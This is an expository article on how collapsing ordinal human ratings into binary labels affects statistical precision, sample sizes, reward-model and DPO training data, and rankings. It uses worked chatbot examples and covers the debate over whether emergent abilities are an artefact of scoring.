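# Effects of binarising ordinal human ratings on analysis and model training

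## Ordinal ratings and the ways they are made binary

An ordinal rating is a judgement made by choosing from ordered categories whose spacing is unknown. Examples include one to five stars, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and "slightly better" or "much better" when a rater compares two texts. People who evaluate or train AI systems collect many of these ratings and often reduce each one to two values, such as pass and fail or chosen and rejected, before doing anything else with it. This reduction is called binarising when it happens after the ratings are collected. Several binarising rules are in common use, and they can produce quite different data from the same ratings.

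### One set of ratings, several binary datasets

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to each of ten prompts, and a rater scores all twenty answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). The ten pairs of scores are 5–4, 5–4, 5–3, 5–2, 4–4, 4–4, 4–3, 4–2, 3–3 and 2–1. The twenty scores comprise four 5s, eight 4s, four 3s, three 2s and one 1, with a median of 4.

| Rule for a pass | Answers kept | Passes | Pass rate |
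|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only ("top box") | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 or 5 ("top two boxes") | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 3 or more | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Drop the 3s, then 4 or 5 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Above the median | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| At or above the median | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The first three rows use a fixed cutpoint, the point on the scale that separates the two values. The pass rate is the share of ratings at or above the cutpoint. Survey researchers call the two highest cutpoints "top box" and "top two boxes".

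A median split divides ratings at the sample median, aiming for two equal halves. On a five-point scale, though, many ratings usually fall exactly on the median. Here eight of the twenty do, and all eight must go to the same side, so one group contains either 20% or 60% of the ratings. The cutpoint also changes with the sample. If most of the chatbot's next twenty answers earn a 5, the median becomes 5, and a 4 that counted as high in the first batch counts as low in the second.

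Some analysts drop the middle category because they think a 3 expresses no judgement either way. The 75% in the table is therefore a percentage of sixteen answers and excludes the four 3s.

The remaining method compares the two answers to each prompt and records only which one scored higher. Three of the ten pairs tie and get no label. The other seven each yield a chosen and a rejected answer, and the 5–4 pairs are labelled in the same way as the 5–2 pair. Each label depends on the other answer in the pair. The chosen answer in the 2–1 pair fails under every rule in the table, and the rejected answer in both 5–4 pairs has a score of 4, which passes under the top-two-boxes rule.

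### Categories, latent scores and thresholds

Ordinal ratings give the order of the categories but not the distances between them. A response time of four seconds is twice a response time of two, but the ratings alone can't show that a 4 is twice a 2, or that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 2 to 3. Averages depend on these distances. If one chatbot earns two 3s and another earns a 1 and a 5, both average 3. Coding the top category as 6 gives the second chatbot the higher average, while coding the bottom category as 0 and leaving the top at 5 gives the first the higher average. Both recodings preserve the order of the categories.

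Ordinal regression models use only the order of the categories and assume nothing about the spacing between them, according to *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* (2022), a guide on the statistician Frank Harrell's website. Recoding the categories while preserving their order changes only the predicted means, not the regression coefficients or the predicted probabilities of reaching a given category.

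The usual construction places a continuous quantity behind the categories. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply it to the training of AI systems. It runs as follows:

- Behind each rating lies a latent score, an unobserved continuous judgement of the answer.
- Thresholds divide the line of possible latent scores into intervals, one for each category. Five categories need four thresholds.
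- The rater reports the category whose interval contains the latent score.

Latent scores vary from one rating to the next, even for answers of the same quality. If they scatter around a typical value s according to a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the result is the proportional odds model:

P(rating at most k) = σ(threshold k − s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

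The logistic function σ(t) turns any number t into a probability. It gives 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.73 at t = 1 and about 0.95 at t = 3. Its inverse turns a probability P into its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The probability of one category is the difference between two neighbouring values of the formula.

Of the twenty ratings above, 5% are at most 1, 20% at most 2, 40% at most 3 and 80% at most 4. With s set to 0, thresholds at −2.94, −1.39, −0.41 and 1.39 reproduce these shares. For a better chatbot with s = 1 and the same rater, the model predicts a pass rate of 40% for the top box (up from 20%), 80% for the top two boxes (up from 60%) and 92% for a 3 or more (up from 80%). The gains in percentage points differ, but the odds of a pass (passes divided by fails) grow by the same factor each time, e or about 2.72, which is how the model got its name.

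*Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* gives a medical example with four levels of pain, in which a treatment with a coefficient of −0.4 multiplies the odds by 0.67, whether the outcome is any pain, at least moderate pain or severe pain. The guide models the probability of a given level or higher, so its signs are reversed. The odds ratio may not be constant in real data, and extensions of the model let it vary along the scale.

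Binarising at a fixed cutpoint keeps one threshold between grades and discards the rest, which makes the analyst's estimates less precise. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes the pass/fail verdicts of automated judges in this way, as a score on an unreported scale compared with a single cutoff. If a judge can award 0, 0.5 or 1 and the developer counts both 0 and 0.5 as "fail", an answer can improve from 0 to 0.5 without changing the verdict.

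Harrell's guide argues that proportional odds is an assumption about a model that may or may not hold, whereas splitting the scale in effect makes an assumption about the data that the analyst already knows is false: that all answers on the same side of the cut are alike. This criticism seems fair when the analyst wants to know whether answers got better overall. It is weaker when the analyst only wants the share of answers below some minimum, because that share is well defined even if those answers differ from one another.

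### Comparing two responses

Much of the human feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons between two responses to one prompt, and these comparisons can also be graded. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated each pair −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3, where −3 means "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" and −1 and 1 mean that Response 1 or Response 2, respectively, is "slightly better". Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, but the researchers did not offer a tie because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. A seventh level, 0, appears in the data only when annotators disagree and their average rounds to zero. The distance from zero is the strength of the preference. A binary preference label discards this strength and records only which response was preferred, which is equivalent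 to using a fixed cutpoint at zero and leaving out the middle category.

The standard model for such labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a number, its reward r, and takes the difference between two rewards, the reward gap, as the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, since the formula uses only the gap. The formula is the same as that of the proportional odds model with the reward gap as s and a single threshold at zero. Afsharrad and colleagues recover the grades by adding more thresholds along the reward gap, so that a small positive gap tends to produce "slightly better" and a large one "much better".

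Developers use such comparisons to fit a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score any response. They then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce responses with higher scores. Alternatively, they skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Collapsing a scale and asking a yes/no question

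Binary ratings may come from collapsing a longer scale or from giving raters only two options, and the difference is easy to overlook once the data are in a file. An analyst who collapses a five-point scale chooses the cutpoint, and anyone who still has the original ratings can choose another. When raters are asked "Is this answer acceptable?", each applies their own threshold, which depends on the wording, and there is no finer rating to go back to. That threshold need not match any of the four possible cutpoints on a five-point scale. For example, a rater who would give an answer a 3 may call it acceptable, although it would fail if the analyst counted only 4s and 5s as passes.

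A binary scale sometimes suits a quality better than a finer one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators judged each model-generated turn in a dialogue. They rated how closely its content matched a reference turn on a five-point scale, but whether it was reasonable on a two-point scale. The researchers had tried finer scales and pairwise comparisons for reasonableness in a pilot, but annotators tended to see a reply as either making sense or not, and struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The data record the two answers as 1 and 5, so a reader could mistake them for ratings on a five-point scale where nobody chose 2, 3 or 4.

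Asking annotators to compare responses can also reveal preferences that their ratings miss. The HelpSteer2 annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 and only then compared the two. Where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. So the two 4–4 pairs and the 3–3 pair in the example at the start may well hide preferences that a direct comparison would have shown. Wang and colleagues also derived preferences from the separate ratings, but these were comparatively poor for training Bradley–Terry models. The researchers hypothesise that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them.

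### Outcome, predictor and training label

The effect of binarising on a result also depends on the rating's role in the analysis. The rating can be an outcome that the analyst wants to estimate or explain, a predictor used to explain something else, or a training label that a model learns to reproduce.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that flags likely mistakes and others did not. Physicians who did not know which visits involved the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits on five-point scales for history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. By this measure, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative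 terms. The cutpoint had a clinical meaning before any ratings were collected, and the physicians had reference examples for every value on the scale, so it had a much firmer basis than a median split would. However, an improvement from 3 to 5, or from 1 to 2, does not change the error count.

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) uses ratings as a predictor, though they came from a language model. The model rated each of 70 software screens as not confusing, slightly confusing or very confusing, and the researchers tested whether its ratings predicted the trouble spots that human participants identified. They merged the upper two levels because the model rated only about two screens "very confusing" in an average run. With so few ratings in the top category, the merger probably lost little information, but the researchers chose it only after a first look at the data.

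Graded training labels are also made binary, as in current work with HelpSteer2 and its larger successor. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons with the same six graded options. The grades are available in both datasets, and both NVIDIA teams trained reward models with methods that keep preference strength. Standard DPO ignores the grades, so a pair with a preference strength of 1 and a pair with a strength of 3 become the same kind of example. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, train policies on both datasets and note that the ordinary DPO objective, their baseline, "uses the preference direction but not its strength".

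Other developers use the grades to decide which pairs to keep, then discard the grades. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta's team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same, and discarded pairs with weaker preferences. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter that uses scores from a judge model rather than human raters. For the safety data, the judge scored several candidate responses to each prompt from 1 to 5. The developers labelled the best response chosen and the worst rejected, and kept the pair if the best scored above 3 and the two were at least one point apart. A pair scored 4 and 3 passes this filter, as does a pair scored 5 and 1, and each becomes one chosen and one rejected response.

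## How much information a cut discards

Binarising five-point ratings reduces precision, so an analysis needs more ratings to compensate. Under the proportional odds model, if raters use all five categories equally, matching the precision of 100 original ratings takes about 133 binarised ratings when the cut falls between 3 and 4, and 200 when it falls between 4 and 5. Cuts that put nearly all ratings on one side require several times more.

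### Fisher information

These figures come from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can estimate a parameter. Here the parameter is s, the typical latent score of a chatbot's answers. Ratings help to locate s only because the probabilities of the categories change when s changes. If a small rise in s makes a 5 much more likely, the share of 5s is a good guide to s. If the probability of a 5 barely moves, it is a poor one. Fisher information adds up this sensitivity over all the categories:

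I(s) = Σ (slope of P_j)² / P_j

P_j is the probability of category j, and its slope is the change in P_j per unit of s. Dividing by P_j accounts for sampling variation, since counts vary more in common categories than in rare ones.

Information from independent ratings adds up, so n ratings carry n × I(s). In large samples, the best estimate of s has a variance of 1 / (n × I(s)). Doubling the information halves the variance, whether the analyst collects twice as many ratings or makes each rating twice as informative. If binary data carry three quarters of the information in the original ratings, the analyst needs 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, times as many ratings for the same variance.

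### Splitting a normal score at its median

Suppose the latent scores follow a normal distribution around s with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst can see them directly. The average of n scores has a variance of 1/n, so each score carries one unit of information. Now suppose the analyst records only whether each score lies above a cutpoint at s, the median:

- The probability of a pass is 0.5.
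- If s rises slightly, the probability of a pass rises by 0.399 times as much. This is the height of the normal curve at its centre, 1/√(2π).
- With two categories, the formula reduces to slope² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a pass. That gives 0.159 / 0.25 = 0.637, or exactly 2/π.

A median split keeps about 64% of the information, so an analyst needs 157 binarised scores to match 100 original ones. No other single cut through a normal distribution keeps more.

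More groups keep more. Cox (1957) studied how to condense observations into a few groups while retaining as much information as possible, and made numerical recommendations for normally distributed data. Choosing the boundaries that maximise Fisher information gives these results:

| Groups | Information kept | Share of scores in each group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50, 50 |
| 3 | 81% | 27, 46, 27 |
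| 4 | 88% | 16, 34, 34, 16 |
| 5 | 92% | 11, 24, 30, 24, 11 |
| 6 | 94% | 7, 18, 25, 25, 18, 7 |

The best groups are largest in the middle. Five groups of equal size would keep 90% of the information, compared with 92% for the best five. Very high and very low scores affect an average most, so separating them from moderately high and low ones preserves more information. The survey *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* describes quartiles and other equal groups as simple and objective but not the most efficient choice for normal data. The problem also arises outside ratings. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, connect Cox's measure with work on classifying cases from grouped measurements and on testing for trends across groups.

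### The logistic case

The proportional odds model uses a logistic distribution in place of the normal, and this leads to a simpler formula. The height of the logistic curve at any point is F(1 − F), where F is the share of scores below that point. Take a category that covers the scores between cumulative shares a and b, so that its probability is p = b − a. When s rises slightly, scores enter the category from below at the rate a(1 − a) and leave it at the top at the rate b(1 − b). The difference between these rates is the slope, which simplifies to p(a + b − 1). Squaring it, dividing by p and adding up the categories gives

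I = Σ p(a + b − 1)² = (1 − Σ p³) / 3

The last step uses the identity p(a + b − 1)² = [(2b − 1)³ − (2a − 1)³] / 6 − p³/3. In the sum, the bracketed terms cancel except at the two ends of the scale, which contribute 1/3 after division by 6.

As the categories become finer, the sum of cubes shrinks towards zero and the information approaches 1/3, the amount in the latent score. A set of categories therefore keeps a share of 1 − Σ p³ of the continuous information.

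If raters use five categories equally, each category has a probability of 0.2, and the cube of 0.2 is 0.008. The five cubes add up to 0.04, so the scale keeps 1 − 0.04 = 96% of the continuous information. A cut between 3 and 4 splits the ratings 60/40. The cubes of those shares are 0.216 and 0.064, so this cut keeps 72%. A cut between 4 and 5 splits the ratings 80/20 and keeps 48%. To match the five-point scale, the analyst needs 0.96 / 0.72 = 1.33 times as many ratings with the first cut and 0.96 / 0.48 = 2 times as many with the second.

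The twenty chatbot ratings in the previous section were less even, with shares of 5%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 20% from lowest to highest. The full five-category scale keeps 92% of the information. The top-two-boxes rule keeps 72% and needs 1.27 times as many ratings as the full scale, while the top-box rule keeps 48% and needs 1.91 times as many. Counting every rating above 1 as a pass would keep 14% and need 6.4 times as many.

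With five equally used categories, dropping the 3s removes a fifth of the sample but keeps 86% of the continuous information, compared with 72% when the 3s count as fails. In a symmetric distribution, the middle category gains about as many answers as it loses when s rises slightly, so its count provides almost no information about s. With the less even shares of the twenty ratings, dropping the 3s keeps 65%, less than the top-two-boxes rule keeps. Dropping the 3s also changes what the analyst estimates, because the odds ratio is larger among the remaining answers than at a fixed cutpoint.

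A median split keeps 75% of the information under the logistic model and 64% under the normal model. Under the normal model, a score of 4 is twice as strong a reason as a score of 2 to raise the estimate of s. The logistic distribution has heavier tails, which make extreme scores less surprising, so their exact size matters less and discarding it loses less information.

An analyst cannot separate s from the thresholds using one chatbot's ratings alone, because adding the same amount to s and to every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparing two chatbots on the same scale avoids the problem, because they share the same thresholds and only the difference in s matters. If both chatbots have the same number of ratings and the difference is small, each rating carries a quarter of the information in the formula, however the analyst groups the categories. The ratios of 1.33 and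 2 therefore still hold.

### Why lopsided cuts cost most

For a single cut with pass rate p, the share 1 − Σ p³ becomes 3p(1 − p). It is greatest at 50% and falls quickly towards either end of the scale:

| Share on the smaller side of the cut | Information kept, normal score | Information kept, logistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 40% | 62% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 27% |
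| 5% | 22% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% | 3% |

A threshold that about 95% of answers pass is worse at detecting a change in quality than one that about 50% pass, even though its pass rate has a smaller standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error). When 95% of answers pass, few of them lie close enough to the threshold for a change in quality to move them across it. With 400 ratings, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points at a 95% pass rate and 2.5 at 50%. An improvement that multiplies the odds of a pass by 1.5 raises a 50% pass rate to 60%, a gain of four standard errors, but raises a 95% pass rate only to 96.6%, a gain of about one and a half standard errors.

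White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, reproduce the sample-size calculation for a flu trial that graded patients on six levels, from death and intensive care up to discharge with all normal activities resumed. The trial needed 322 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.77. By the formula above, the six levels keep about 91% of the continuous information. Recording only whether a patient died or needed intensive care, which the designers expected for 5.4% of the control group, would keep 12%. The trial would then need roughly 2,400 patients to have the same chance of detecting that odds ratio.

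Binarising can discard almost no further information when most ratings already fall in one category. If 80% of a chatbot's answers earn a 5 and each of the other categories gets 5%, the full scale keeps only 49% of the continuous information, because most of the ratings are tied. A cut between 4 and 5 keeps 48%, but a cut between 3 and 4 keeps 38%. When most ratings are in one category, a scale that separates those answers would help more than a better analysis of the existing ratings.

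### Which categories are worth keeping

The formula also shows that merging two neighbouring categories with shares p and q lowers the share of information kept by 3pq(p + q). This loss is never negative, so merging never adds information, and it is small when either category is rare. Merging two categories of 20% each loses 4.8 percentage points, while merging a category of 1% with one of 39% loses about half a point.

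Merging categories can never raise Fisher information in non-logistic models either. It preserves all the information only when the probabilities of both categories change in the same proportion as s changes. In *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021) prove that merging also lowers a different measure of information, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, because a merged category is more probable than either of the originals. This proof alone does not show how much precision an analyst loses, so they also calculate the variances of regression coefficients before and after merging.

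White and colleagues take a binary outcome and split it in different places. They start with a bad outcome that affects 40% of one group and 20% of the other, for which a trial needs 216 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. They then assume the same odds ratio at every cutpoint:

- Separating off the worst 1% of the control group leaves the requirement at 216.
- Adding another level, for the next worst 9%, reduces it to 212.
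- Leaving the bad outcome whole and dividing the good one, which covers 60% of the control group, into two halves of 30% reduces it to 154.

The large category is worth dividing because it contains the most ties. However, White and colleagues warn that dividing the good outcomes can let minor differences outweigh serious ones when the odds ratio isn't constant. A treatment that keeps people out of hospital without saving lives could then appear to prevent deaths. Similarly, a chatbot that gets 5s for many answers that would have been rated 4 could appear to give fewer dangerous answers when it doesn't.

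Julious, Campbell and colleagues (2000), in *Sample sizes for cancer trials where Health Related Quality of Life*, show the same pattern with an anxiety questionnaire. They used lung cancer patients' scores to plan a hypothetical trial that would raise the share of patients without clinical anxiety from 27.1% to 40%. With a binary outcome, the trial needs 414 patients. Separating "normal" from "borderline" scores reduces this only to 400, because just 8% of patients scored as normal and 73% remained grouped together as clinical cases. Also separating severe cases from other clinical cases reduces it to 310. Using all 15 categories would reduce it to 282, so the fourth category accounts for most of the possible reduction.

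Extra categories soon add little information, even when raters use them evenly. With k equally used categories, the share of information kept is 1 − 1/k², which is 75% for two categories, 89% for three, 94% for four, 96% for five and 99% for ten. Going from two categories to five therefore cuts the number of ratings needed for the same information by more than a fifth, while going from five to ten cuts it by only 3%. Julious and colleagues conclude that no more than five categories are usually needed. Iannario and colleagues find considerable gains up to about seven categories and marginal gains beyond ten, but in models with strong predictors, where extra categories add more information.

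### From information to the number of ratings

The quantity 1 − Σ p³ appears in a sample-size formula that Whitehead published in 1993 and that White and colleagues set out in full. For two equal groups, the total number of ratings is

N = 12 (z₁ + z₂)² / (d² (1 − Σ p³))

Here d is the logarithm of the odds ratio the analyst wants to detect, and p is each category's share averaged over the two groups. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability that the test finds a difference of that size if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

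Take a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot gets better ratings than the old one. Each answer gets one rating from 1 to 5, and over both versions the raters use the five categories equally. For a power of 80%, each version needs the following number of ratings:

| Odds ratio to detect | All five categories | Cut between 3 and 4 | Cut between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 103 | 137 | 205 |
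| 1.5 | 299 | 398 | 597 |
| 1.2 | 1,476 | 1,968 | 2,952 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise in the pass rate from about 35% to 45% with the lower cutpoint, or from 17% to 23% with the higher one. Binarising multiplies the number of ratings needed by the same factor in every row, but the number of additional ratings grows as the difference gets smaller. With the lower cutpoint, an odds ratio of 2 requires 34 additional ratings per version. An odds ratio of 1.2 requires 492, which may be a sizeable part of an annotation budget.

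Often the developer can't collect more ratings. With 299 ratings per version and a true odds ratio of 1.5, binarising between 3 and 4 lowers the power from 80% to 68%. Binarising between 4 and 5 lowers it to 51%, so the developer would miss a real improvement about half the time. Confidence intervals for the log odds ratio become 15% wider with the lower cut and 41% wider with the higher. Binarising 10,000 five-point ratings in effect discards 2,500 of them with the lower cut and 5,000 with the higher.

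Medical studies report similar reductions in sample size. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* describes simulations based on patients with stroke and traumatic brain injury, in which ordinal analysis needed substantially fewer patients than binary analysis to detect differences between hospitals and produced no more false alarms. The study also cites earlier work on clinical trials in which ordinal analysis reduced sample sizes by up to 40%. At a 40% reduction, binary analysis needs 1.67 times as many patients as ordinal analysis, which is between the two multiples in the chatbot example.

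### Large differences, small samples and other complications

Whitehead's formula assumes that the groups differ only slightly, but it works well for comparing two groups even when the difference is large. White and colleagues tested it with 100,000 simulated trials at each of several odds ratios, using the flu trial's outcome scale and sample sizes that should have given about 90% power. The simulated power was 90.1% with an odds ratio of 0.8 and 88.4% with an odds ratio of 0.2, which is a very large effect.

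The small-effect formula can understate how much information a cut discards when a regression has a strong predictor. In the simplest model that Iannario and colleagues examine, a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 4.5. They space the thresholds equally, so the five categories receive about 5%, 24%, 43%, 24% and 5% of the responses. For these shares, the formula implies that a median split needs 1.2 times as many responses as the full scale, but the variances they calculate imply about 1.8 times as many.

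When a predictor is strong, typical latent scores vary widely between cases. Many cases then lie far from any single cut, so whether they pass or fail is nearly certain in advance. A scale with several thresholds usually has one near each case, so rare categories can also matter more when the predictor is strong. In this model, reducing five categories to three by merging each end category with its neighbour raises the variance by 22%, although each end category holds only 5% of responses. Many of the cases with very high or very low predictor values fall in those end categories.

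Even more information is lost in their most complex model, which includes a continuous predictor, a yes/no predictor and the interaction between them. Reducing ten categories to two multiplies the combined variance of the coefficients by 5.9 with a logistic latent score and by 11.7 with a normal one. A comparison of two releases of one chatbot will usually be close to the small-effect case, but the 1.33 in the chatbot example may be too low for an analysis that includes a strong predictor of ratings, such as the difficulty of the prompt.

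A longer scale keeps its advantage in small samples. Analysts often merge categories in advance because some may go unused when there are few respondents. Iannario and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size and scale length in their complex model, with a logistic latent score. The average squared error was about the same for 200 respondents on an eleven-category scale as for 400 on a three-category scale. With 50 respondents, 82% of the eleven-category samples had at least one unused category, but the longer scale still gave the smaller error.

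Their real data show a more modest gain. Breast cancer patients had marked their quality of life on a continuous line, giving 2,473 assessments. Iannario and colleagues divided the line into between 3 and 15 equal intervals. The standard error for the effect of body surface area fell from 0.332 with three intervals to 0.270 with fifteen. Matching that precision with three intervals would take about 1.5 times as many assessments. The test statistic for this effect rose from 1.12 to 2.68, but mostly because the estimate itself nearly doubled. Extra precision alone would not be expected to change the estimate that much, which may be a sign that the odds ratio was not constant along the scale.

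The sample-size calculation for the chatbot also assumes independent ratings. If three raters judge each of 100 answers, the 300 ratings carry less information about the chatbot than ratings of 300 different answers would, because an unusually easy or hard prompt affects all three ratings of its answer. The developer would then need more ratings than the table shows, and the ratio of binary to five-point ratings needed could also change.

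The calculation compares a five-point rating with a binarised version of the same rating, but a team that has not yet collected its data could ask a yes/no question instead, which may be quicker to answer. If the latent scores are equally noisy under both questions and 40% of answers are yes, the yes/no question must take less than three quarters as long as the five-point question to give more precision per hour of work. If 20% are yes, it must take less than half as long.

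## How the choice of cutpoint changes estimates and rankings

Two analysts can binarise the same ratings at different cutpoints and report improvements of different sizes, or even rank two systems in opposite orders, without either making a mistake. If 4 means good and 5 means excellent, the pass rate is the share of answers rated at least good with a cut at 4 but only the share rated excellent with a cut at 5, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

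### One improvement at several cutpoints

Under the proportional odds model, the true odds ratio is the same at every cutpoint, so binarising makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The difference between two pass rates is easier to understand, but it depends heavily on the cutpoint even when the model holds.

Suppose latent scores follow a normal distribution and a new version of a chatbot raises them all by 0.3 standard deviations:

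| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Gain (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% | 3.9 | 1.86 |
| 20% | 29.4% | 9.4 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 11.8 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 87.3% | 7.3 | 1.72 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.98 |

The gain is largest at the middle cutpoints, where the most answers lie just below the cut. The odds ratio would be the same in every row if the latent score followed a logistic distribution, but it varies a little when the score is normally distributed, so even a uniform improvement can depart slightly from proportional odds.

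Relative changes also depend on the cutpoint. The same shift reduces failures by 24% when half the old answers failed, and by 48% when only 5% did. In the Nairobi study of clinical decision support, diagnostic errors, defined as ratings of 1 or 2, fell by 16%. A stricter or looser definition could give a different percentage, even if the tool's odds ratio were the same at every cutpoint.

Pass rates can also make an equal improvement look larger on some prompts than on others. Suppose the old chatbot passes on 50% of easy prompts and 5% of hard ones, and the new version raises latent scores by 0.3 standard deviations on both. The pass rate rises by 11.8 points on easy prompts and 3.9 on hard ones, so the new version seems to help three times as much with easy prompts. With a lower cut, at which the old chatbot passes on 95% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, the gains are 2.4 points on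 easy prompts and 11.8 on hard ones, so the new version seems to help mainly with hard prompts.

Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction. Here it comes entirely from how far each group of answers lies from the cutpoint. A developer can use the gains directly to see how many more users will get an acceptable answer, but the gains are poor evidence about which prompts the new training helped.

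### Sudden jumps from steady progress

Steady progress can look like a breakthrough for the same reason. If each release of a chatbot raises latent scores by half a standard deviation, and the cutpoint is 2.5 standard deviations above the first release's average score, the first nine releases have pass rates of 0.6%, 2%, 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84% and 93%. The early releases seem to achieve almost nothing, the middle ones gain as much as 19 percentage points each, and then progress appears to slow. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because with 100 ratings the first release has a more than 50% chance of having no passes.

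In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from a similar effect of the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long (a token is a digit, word or piece of a word), and a model gets each token right with probability p. If tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5, but all-or-nothing accuracy rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation gave curves much like the published ones.

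"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from the scoring rule, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of token corrections needed, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The second is more like binarising a rating, because a rise in the correct option's probability earns nothing unless it makes that option the most probable.

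Later work has not settled the matter. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting token corrections is an odd way to measure arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 needs one correction but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic axis, which can make a rise from under 10% accuracy to nearly 100% look gradual.

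Some abrupt improvements in model performance persist even when scores are not binarised. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance started to improve at about the same point in training whether measured by accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct answer or a squared prediction error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring but still reports abrupt changes under continuous measures.

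Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained models of the same size from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The chance of success rises smoothly with size, but a researcher who trains only one model per size may see a sudden leap. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of loss. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

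A jump in a pass rate is weak evidence of an abrupt change in the system. A developer who still has the original ratings can check whether the jump appears at other cutpoints. If the jump appears at a different release for each cutpoint, steady progress is the more likely explanation.

### Rankings that reverse

In the examples so far, moving the cutpoint changes the size of an improvement but not its direction, but it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose raters give system A 60% fours and 40% threes, and system B 50% fives and 50% threes. If ratings of four or more count as positive, A leads by 60% to 50%, whereas if only fives count, B leads by 50% to 0%.

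| Measure | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, cut at 3 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Pass rate, cut at 4 | 60% | 50% | A |
| Pass rate, cut at 5 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Average rating | 3.6 | 4.0 | B |

A developer who needs as many answers as possible rated 4 or higher should choose A, while someone who generates many drafts and keeps only the excellent ones should choose B. If we draw one rating at random from each system, B's is higher 50% of the time, A's is higher 30% and they tie 20%. This comparison uses only the order of the categories and favours B, but it doesn't measure how often each system scores at least 4, which is what matters to the developer.

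The average is closely related to the pass rates. On a scale from 1 to 5,

average = 1 + P(2 or more) + P(3 or more) + P(4 or more) + P(5)

because a rating of 4, for example, passes the cuts at 2, 3 and 4 and so adds three to the starting value of 1. For system A this gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.6. Averaging the category numbers thus amounts to adding up the pass rates at all four cuts with equal weight. Unequal spacing between the categories would change the weights. A's lead at the cut of 4 is 10 points and B's lead at the cut of 5 is 50 points, so A would have the higher average only if the step from 3 to 4 were worth more than five times the step from 4 to 5.

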